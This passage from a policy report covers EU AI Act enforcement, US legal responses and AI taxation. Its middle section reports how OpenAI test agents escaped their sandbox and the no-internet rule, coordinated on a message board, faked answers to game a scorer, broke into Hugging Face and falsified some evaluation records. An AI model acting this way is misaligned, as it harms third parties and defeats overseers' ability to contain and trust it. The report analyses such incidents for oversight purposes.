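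In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister also wanted a pause, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wanted one for the high-risk rules. The American government was attacking European technology rules in general. More than a hundred campaign groups opposed the Omnibus because they feared it would weaken people's rights.

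The companies' complaint was reasonable, because the European bodies writing the standards that translate the law into practical steps had missed their deadlines. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay should give firms access to those standards. A firm cannot easily prove that its data are "sufficiently representative" if nobody has agreed how to measure that. However, the fixed dates apply whether or not the standards are finished, so the same argument could lead to another delay in 2027.

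People such as job applicants must wait another 16 months for these protections, though data-protection and discrimination law still apply. They may wait longer, because systems already on sale when the rules begin are largely exempt until their makers change them significantly.

The new ban shows that the EU can also move quickly. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under a different law, after manipulated sexual images from its AI tool Grok appeared there. Legislators had banned such systems by July, partly because an amending bill was already before Parliament and hardly anyone wanted to defend the product.

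### What the AI Office has enforced

The Office began using its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

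The Act faced a harder test after two incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission's spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

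By early December the Commission had only asked questions and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. But it also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that stem from the models' "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The companies can argue that this phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that they never meant their agents to leave it.

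The Commission's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since an agent that breaks into a company does the same damage before its release as after. The companies' reading may be closer to the exemption's wording. If the companies win, the Act will be weakest for developers' most capable models, where it matters most, because those models are usually still unreleased.

### Whether foreign developers complied

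Most of the relevant developers signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. Among the large American companies, Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds both, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

Before August 2026, cooperation depended on companies' goodwill. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model with strong hacking abilities, while Anthropic was slower to share its Claude Mythos model and declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came too late. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

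Accounts conflict on how the EU learned about the break-ins. A Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* said both companies had reported them before they became public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's case from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and Parliament did not.

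Compliance has been worse on training data. Euractiv found that many developers had published summaries with little detail or none. These summaries could help authors and publishers find out whether a company had used their work, so developers facing copyright claims have a financial reason to keep the summaries vague. Foreign companies have therefore mostly cooperated with the AI Office, but less readily where openness could cost them money.

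### Too slow, too burdensome or too weak

The table above supports the charge that the Act is slow. Defenders reply that the Act sets general duties and leaves the details to measures that the Commission can update faster, such as the Code and the computing threshold. The duty to assess loss of control, for example, already existed when the agents escaped. The delay came more from enforcement than from the content of the rules, and legislators could have shortened it by giving the AI Office its powers when the duties began in August 2025.

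The Commission estimated in 2021 that a high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these add roughly 5 to 9 percent to the price. Critics think the true cost is higher, especially for small firms without lawyers. This objection is much less convincing for frontier models, since a company that spends hundreds of millions on training can afford to test the model and report the results.

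The claim that the Act is too weak has the best evidence behind it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three research and campaign groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to check these claims itself, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests, which would take more staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when its powers began. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare.

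In its defence, the Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. This is sensible when a regulator knows less than the companies it supervises, because they will explain more if it is not yet threatening to fine them. But it works only if they believe that the fines will eventually come. The Omnibus may have weakened that belief by showing that enough pressure can postpone a duty days before it starts.

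Legislators can also strengthen the law by the same procedure, as they did with the new ban. So the Act does well at letting the governed correct it, but companies with a lot at stake are better organised to seek corrections than job applicants are.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through the EU's market. If the European market is too large to abandon and a separate European version costs too much, a company will follow the European rule everywhere. In 2023 Apple switched new iPhones worldwide to the USB-C charging port after the EU made it compulsory. Other governments may also copy EU laws, as many did with the EU's data-protection rules.

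Some of the AI Act's requirements should spread because companies will apply them worldwide. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so a safety test done for Europe also protects a customer in Brazil. However, companies can more easily vary their services by region. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from Europe because it considered the rules unpredictable, and a company could comply with the Act's bans in Europe while selling the banned product elsewhere. Like the Act, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, combines duties for important uses with extra duties for models above a computing threshold, but this similarity does not prove that the Act influenced it.

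The EU relies on diplomacy as well as its market. Uuk reports that officials are renewing their push for a global agreement through the UN and the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. They have reason to, since American trade pressure works against the Brussels effect. In August 2025, Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A European regulator who fines an American company therefore has to consider that European carmakers might face tariffs in response.

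### What the Act leaves out

The Act does almost nothing about who receives the gains from AI. It contains no tax on developers' profits, no public stake in their companies and no support for people who lose their jobs. This is partly because the EU adopted the Act mainly under its power to harmonise the single market, which comes from a treaty article that excludes taxes and the rights of employees. EU tax laws generally need the consent of all 27 governments, including those of low-tax countries such as Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters.

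From December 2027, an employer that uses AI to choose which workers to dismiss will have to tell workers that it does so and have a person oversee the system. The Act will not impose these duties on an employer that dismisses all its workers because AI can do their work.

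## The July 2026 agent break-in and the response of American law

European officials can use the AI Act to ask OpenAI how its agents escaped. The United States, where OpenAI is based, had no comparable federal law when the agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, so American officials turned to much older statutes. The episode is a fair test of Goldstein and Salib's claim that liberal institutions correct their errors, because something had clearly gone wrong and the damage was small enough that everyone could still learn from it.

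### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into practice software. It left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

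The best outside account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

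Many agents had received problems with no solution, and within hours they found a way to fake the answers. They then planned for a check by the automatic scorer that might expose the fakes, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. METR found that fewer were after the test's solutions, the motive OpenAI (2026) gave in its first statement. The scorer didn't run the check they had planned for, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

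Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the METR report, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is only mildly reassuring, because while some agents refused to take part in the attack because they thought it was wrong, others recognised that it was outside their task and joined anyway. Those that joined would presumably have attacked a hospital's computers too if they had expected to find clues there.

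METR's investigation had limits that an official inspection might avoid. OpenAI set the dates and questions it covered, excluded the quality of its own safeguards, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

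### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff begin an investigation and close some of the gaps |
| 8 July | Agents in the resumed tests build a new message board |
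| 11 July | Hundreds of agents are attacking Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve evidence |
| 14 October | The Federal Trade Commission sends subpoenas |
| 16 November | California sues |

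OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, calls the incident a "warning shot" and admits that the people who handled the July outage did not know what the message board meant. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It thinks the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The company paused some training, isolated its tests more strictly and told staff to stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

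Correction was quick once the failure became public, with OpenAI taking responsibility five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Before the disclosure, agents had been evading their restrictions for two months without any outside body noticing. Voters can correct only the failures they know about, and they learned of this one because the agents happened to attack a company that detected and disclosed the attack.

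### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

Few existing laws fit the case. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intentional access to a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but it may value its relationship with OpenAI more than damages. The two companies worked together on the repairs, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI. Enforcement therefore fell mostly to public officials.

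The states acted first. A group of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to keep all material on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter makes destroying evidence much riskier, though it doesn't prove wrongdoing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, then sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

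The FTC can issue a subpoena, which is a demand for evidence, without proving any wrongdoing. To win a case, it would have to show that a company's practices were deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Weak containment of dangerous agents could be unfair, but the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, not only to one technology company.

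An FTC case usually ends in an order to change the practice, often lasting 20 years, and the FTC can generally fine a company only if it later breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. The process is also slow. Hackers first broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers in 2008. The FTC sued over its poor security in 2012 and settled in 2015 without a fine. On that timetable, OpenAI and Anthropic could release several generations of models before an order took effect.

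### California's lawsuit

California went further. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition. Public nuisance is a very old idea that lets the state stop conduct that endangers the community, such as polluting a river. Unfair competition in California covers unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices.

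To win the nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with something the public shares, and that this affected a considerable number of people. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can reply that the agents did serious damage to only one outside company and used software flaws nobody knew about. But OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

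The deception claim looks stronger. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone relied on them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own August report supports part of this, since it describes a missing monitor and overlooked warnings. But Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI writes that its own alert came first and that it notified Hugging Face.

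Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also wants civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation. The maximum total would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted misleading assurances to a million customers.

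OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant but a weak defence, because a widely known danger is easier to foresee.

A judgment is probably years away. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 over misleading marketing of pelvic implants and won at trial in 2020, and the company's last appeal failed in 2023. At the same pace, OpenAI would face a first judgment in mid-2030 and a final one in 2033. A judge could issue a temporary order much sooner, and the company could settle at any time. The suit may be useful before judgment, because the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. Bonta says OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

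The suit gives other companies a reason to publish less about their own incidents, because the admissions in OpenAI's detailed public report now help the state's case. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem by making failure to report an offence.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and over the whole industry

At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over a different matter, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide or violence. Florida sued in June, before the break-in, and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Its claims include negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Like much of consumer law, these cases concern a product on sale and the people who used it. The states still have to prove that the chatbot contributed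 to the injury, which may be difficult after a suicide. But courts have long experience with such questions, and much less with an unreleased model that attacks a third party.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes a broader approach. In it, four campaign groups ask a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose developers they say have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. Even if the groups can show this, one judge would have to decide how a whole industry may do research, with no agency to work out the details. A legislature is better suited to that decision, though the groups can reasonably answer that Congress has not made it.

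### The rules in force

The states have regulated frontier models mainly through transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in might qualify under that clause, though this is open to dispute. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, was not due to take effect until January 2027, and Illinois passed one in 2026.

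In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The government cannot use the review to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

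After the break-in, Trump still held that the government should cooperate with AI companies. In September, at the launch of another order and an industry accord, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Officials also drafted an order to create a body through which developers would regulate themselves, but the order stalled, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

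Trump has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists a December 2025 executive order on a national framework, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since 50 different ones would burden small companies most. But without a binding federal rule, removing the state laws would leave mainly the general statutes that the FTC and California are now using.

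### Licensing AI like aircraft

A month before the break-in, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed replacing this arrangement with rules closer to those for aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and can ground it later. Amodei wants outside experts to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

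Amodei previously supported only transparency laws, because he feared that rules written before the dangers were clear would target the wrong ones. He says Anthropic has made this mistake in its voluntary policies, where requirements of little value can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and that stricter rules may follow if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

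Critics of licensing worry that it favours large firms. Testing that costs $5 million per model would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model and 10 percent to the cost of a $50 million model. Large developers can also afford to help write the standards. A high computing threshold would exempt most small firms, at least until smaller models become as dangerous as large ones. Anthropic would probably gain from rules that it can easily meet, which is a reason to examine where the threshold is set.

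The risk of political abuse seems more serious. A president who can block a model could punish a company for its politics, or press it to change what its chatbot says about him. During the Watergate scandal, associates of Richard Nixon challenged the licences of two television stations owned by the Washington Post's parent company. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers, require outside evidence and add protections against favouritism. Courts could then overturn an arbitrary refusal, but if the case took a year, the model might be obsolete by the time the company won. Any such law would need fast appeals and published reasons.

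Amodei would accept private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, but private testing can fail too. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it. AI models may also interfere with their own tests. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it examined, apparently to try out the method. Evaluators would therefore need records that the models could not alter.

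Blocking releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Amodei's security standards might have helped, if they covered containment. Aviation regulation is a better model here than his essay, since the FAA also regulates test flights. An experimental aircraft needs its own certificate, and pilots normally have to test it over water or thinly populated land. A similar rule for AI would require developers to get the test environment approved before running a highly capable model with reduced safeguards.

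### Anthropic's six-week delay

Until such a law exists, the companies decide for themselves when to slow down. OpenAI said in August that its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold. On 30 November, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

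In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median estimate that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that may be wrong, but even a postponement several times as long would be short.

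The pause still has some value. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft or an escape, whether or not the pause delays the next breakthrough. It also shows that a leading company can slow down without collapsing. But the commitment problem remains, because Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes and has filed to sell shares to the public, and the new shareholders may be less patient. Under a rule that applied to every leading developer, each would lose less by pausing, and dangerous systems would be delayed longer.

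### What liability can handle

Liability, the duty to answer for harm after it happens, suits accidents like the Hugging Face break-in quite well. The victim survived, the company responsible is known and can pay, and investigators have that company's records. Liability also lets developers choose their own precautions, which helps when they understand their systems better than any regulator does. If courts make carelessness expensive enough, other companies will improve their containment without a separate rule for every test.

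Liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans a test with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $5 billion because it can lose at most its own value. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worth it for society but a net loss for shareholders.

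Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, since insurers would charge careless companies more. However, the campaign groups' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

More money would not solve the problem if the harm were irreversible. Compensation cannot restore the dead, and courts cannot hold people responsible for a disaster if those people now control the courts. The threat of a lawsuit could still deter some developers, but it does little to deter one who thinks the danger is negligible or expects a rival to take the same risk anyway. Prior approval is better for the few activities that could cause such harm, despite its drawbacks, because it can prevent the harm. American law already uses both approaches for nuclear power. An operator needs a licence before starting a reactor,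 and since 1957 a special law has provided for compensation, up to a limit, after an accident.

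## The global minimum tax and the taxation of AI profits

Courts can make an AI company pay for the damage it does, but they cannot make it share its ordinary profits. Governments do that through taxes, and most collect far more from wages than from profits. If companies replaced much of their staff with AI, wage tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support.

### How much a tax on wages can raise

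Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate that a tax on wages can raise at most a share s / (1 + εs) of national output, where s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5 percent less.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
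| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American governments now collect about 25 percent of output in taxes of all kinds. If the labour share were 30 percent, even an 87 percent tax on wages would barely raise that much.

Revenue from wage taxes could still grow if AI made the economy much larger. If output rose tenfold while the labour share fell from 60 to 10 percent, total wages would rise by two-thirds. The government could then pay for today's services out of wage taxes, but it could do little about the gap between workers and owners.

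### From wages to spending to capital

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to change their main tax twice. They favour consumption taxes, such as value-added tax (VAT), while AI is replacing workers but people still do most of the consuming. A 25 percent tax on top of prices takes 20 percent of everyone's spending power, since a person with $100 can buy goods worth $80, whether the money came from a job, an inheritance or shares in an AI company. The tax also doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same this year and next. A tax on investment income does, so people build less capital.

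The model returns the revenue from its flat consumption tax in equal payments to everyone, so the poor can receive more than they pay. If each person receives $10,000 a year, someone who buys goods worth $20,000 pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $5,000 ahead, while someone who buys goods worth $1 million pays $250,000.

Their advice against taxing capital does not apply to what economists call rent, meaning any return above what investors needed to go ahead. Suppose a company would have built a data centre for a return of 8 percent but earns 30 percent because its competitors cannot get chips. The government could tax the extra 22 points heavily and the company would still have built it. In practice it is hard to tell rent from the return on a risky investment that succeeded.

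Consumption taxes raise little if the owners of AI hardly consume. A billionaire who reinvests all his income pays no VAT on it, and AI systems that control their own resources might spend them on more computers. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent of the capital each year. With other plausible assumptions, it is about 11 percent. The model assumes that the AI systems pay the tax, but a government that depended on them for most of its economy might struggle to collect it.

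The same reasoning applies to proposals by OpenAI and others to tax AI directly. A tax on computing hardware or robots discourages investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep it for the last stage. Until then, they see more use for a tax on AI services that consumers buy, with businesses exempt. A household would pay the tax on a chatbot subscription, but a hospital would not pay it on software that analyzes scans.

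Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to prepare before the revenue disappears. Governments can improve their VAT systems and learn to identify rents now. They can also acquire shares in AI companies, for example through a tax that companies pay in shares. The shares act as insurance, since they pay most if income shifts from wages to profits, and governments lose little if it doesn't. In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Lockwood are more cautious and call early action an alternative to waiting for a crisis.

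### Why one country struggles to tax capital

A country can raise its VAT without much fear that people will emigrate. Capital moves abroad more easily, and it can do so in two ways.

An AI developer in a high-tax country can shift profits on paper by transferring the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then paying that subsidiary a large fee to use the model. Most of the profit then appears in the low-tax country, even though the engineers and customers have not moved.

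A company can also move its real investment. Data centres stay where they are, but they wear out, and companies choose where to build the next ones. Suppose investors have 100 in each of two countries and one country raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country needs about eight years to get twice as much capital as its neighbour. If capital earns 100 percent, as it might in a fully automated economy, the low-tax country has three times as much after one year. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses this kind of example to argue that automation will make capital harder to tax. It adds that companies can build a robot factory almost anywhere because it needs no local workforce.

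### How a top-up works

The global minimum tax is the main international answer to both problems. It applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million and sets a minimum tax rate of 15 percent on their profits in each country. The country where the profit appears has the first right to top up its own tax to 15 percent. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect the difference. If that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can. A low-tax country gains little by staying below 15 percent, because another government can collect the tax it gives up.

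A group that books a profit of 1,000 in a country with an effective tax rate of 5 percent pays 50 there. That rate is 10 points below the 15 percent floor, so the group owes another 100 before allowances. The rules exempt part of the profit in proportion to the group's real activity in that country. For 2026 the exempt amount is 9.4 percent of payroll plus 7.4 percent of the book value of tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. Both percentages fall to 5 percent by 2033.

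Suppose the group has a payroll of 800 and tangible assets of 500. It then dismisses staff who cost 600 a year and spends that money on AI instead. It can either buy equipment that lasts five years, eventually holding machines worth about 1,500 at any one time, or rent computing power from another company.

| | Before | Owns data centres | Rents computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
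| Payroll | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Tangible assets | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Exempt profit | 112.2 | 166.8 | 55.8 |
| Top-up tax at 10% | 88.8 | 83.3 | 94.4 |

A group that replaces people with its own data centres pays slightly less top-up tax, because the rules count the whole value of a machine every year but only one year's wages. Economists who want to exempt the normal return on capital might not object. The country loses more from the tax it no longer collects on wages. If it taxed them at 30 percent, it loses 180 a year, and the top-up tax replaces none of that.

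Since January 2026 countries have also had more room to compete for data centres with tax breaks. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), the official text of the latest changes, lets a group count the tax it saves through certain breaks for investment and production as tax paid. The usual limit is 5.5 percent of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is greater. In the example, 600 of depreciation on the new equipment would allow tax breaks of 33.

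### The American exception

More than 130 countries and territories agreed on the minimum tax in October 2021, in talks run by the OECD. They called it a "common approach", which means that no country has to adopt the rules but all accept that others may apply them. The first countries began applying the rules in 2024. Another part of the deal would have let countries tax some of the largest companies' profits according to where their customers were, but it needed a treaty that never came into force.

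On the first day of his second term, Donald Trump declared that the global tax deal had "no force or effect in the United States", as Bruegel's *Has global minimum tax survived Trump* (2026) recounts. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax aimed at countries whose taxes it thought unfair to Americans. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the minimum tax, and in return American lawmakers dropped the retaliatory tax, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*. In January 2026 the 147 countries and territories now in the talks accepted this exemption, known as the "side-by-side" arrangement.

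Under the OECD text, a multinational group with its parent in a qualifying country can opt out of top-up taxes charged by its home country and by third countries. It still owes any top-up tax that a country charges on profit booked there, and that country must treat all groups alike. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), the United States was the only qualifying country when the arrangement began, and American groups remained under the full rules for 2024 and 2025. Other countries may apply in 2027 or 2028. Each government has to change its own law, as HM Treasury's *International agreement on the Global Minimum Tax system* (2026) explains for Britain.

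The argument for the exception is that the United States already has a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits. That tax applies to a company's combined foreign profits, not to its profits in each country. Suppose an American company earns 1,000 in a country that takes 5 percent and 1,000 in another that takes 25 percent, so it pays 300 abroad. The American tax is 12.6 percent of the combined profit, or 252, before credits. The company can subtract 90 percent of its foreign taxes, or 270, so it owes nothing more. The global rules would charge 100 on the profit in the low-tax country, before allowances.

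A low-tax country now has less to lose by not charging a top-up tax, because no other country will collect that tax from American groups. But it would also have to give up the top-up from all other groups, which makes that choice less attractive. The governments have promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and to look for companies that move profits or headquarters to take advantage of it. The exception matters a great deal for AI because most companies that build frontier models are American.

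### What the tax raises

| OECD estimate | Share of corporate tax worldwide | Amount a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast in 2023 | 9% | About $220 billion |
| Forecast in 2024 | 6.5 to 8.1% | $155 to 192 billion |
| Revenue in 2024, estimated in 2026 | 2.4 to 3.4% | $90 to 124 billion |
| Forecast in 2026, with the American exception | 3.2 to 5.4% | $91 to 155 billion |

Regfollower, a tax news service, reports that the 2024 forecast is based on data for 2017 to 2020. Thomas, reporting for Reuters, gives the estimate for the first year, before the exception applied. The latest forecast is in EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Its percentages are shares of a smaller total than the first-year percentages, so the dollar amounts are the better comparison.

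The midpoint of the OECD's forecast range fell by about 30 percent between the last two forecasts. The exception may have contributed to the drop, but the OECD also used newer data and had a better idea of which countries would take part. Just over 60 countries had adopted the rules by July 2026.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the tax raises too little revenue to justify the paperwork. He also thinks countries could have achieved much the same by taxing their own companies' foreign profits, as the United States did. This second point is partly right, since the largest tax increases were among groups whose home countries had such a rule. But a country that acts alone gives its companies a reason to move their headquarters, as dozens of American companies did before 2017.

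So far the tax seems to have done little economic harm. OECD (2026) found no statistically significant fall in investment or jobs in the first year among groups covered by the rules, compared with other groups. Michel replies that one year is too short and that investment could eventually fall by about 8 percent, based on recent estimates of how firms react to taxes. The first point is fair, because companies plan large projects years ahead. The 8 percent is a projection from other taxes, most of which, unlike this one, do not exempt part of the return on buildings and machines.

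Even the highest current estimate of revenue from the minimum tax, $155 billion a year, is less than $20 for each person in the world. The tax makes avoidance harder for companies, but at 15 percent it could not replace taxes on wages.

### The case for a global tax on capital

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel want something much stronger. Their December 2025 essay revises the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and wages rose. This check on inequality stops working if robots can use the hammers.

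In an invented example of compounding, one family has 100 times as much wealth as another, earns 8 percent a year on it and saves four-fifths of that return, so its wealth grows by 6.4 percent a year. The poorer family earns 5 percent and saves a fifth, so its wealth grows by 1 percent. After 50 years the richer family has about 1,350 times as much wealth as the poorer one. In today's economy the poorer family's children could close some of the gap by working, but not if wages became negligible.

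Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1 percent. About half of that group's wealth is in real estate, typically their own homes, which would gain little from automation. Private firms, which small investors can rarely buy into, have grown from 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

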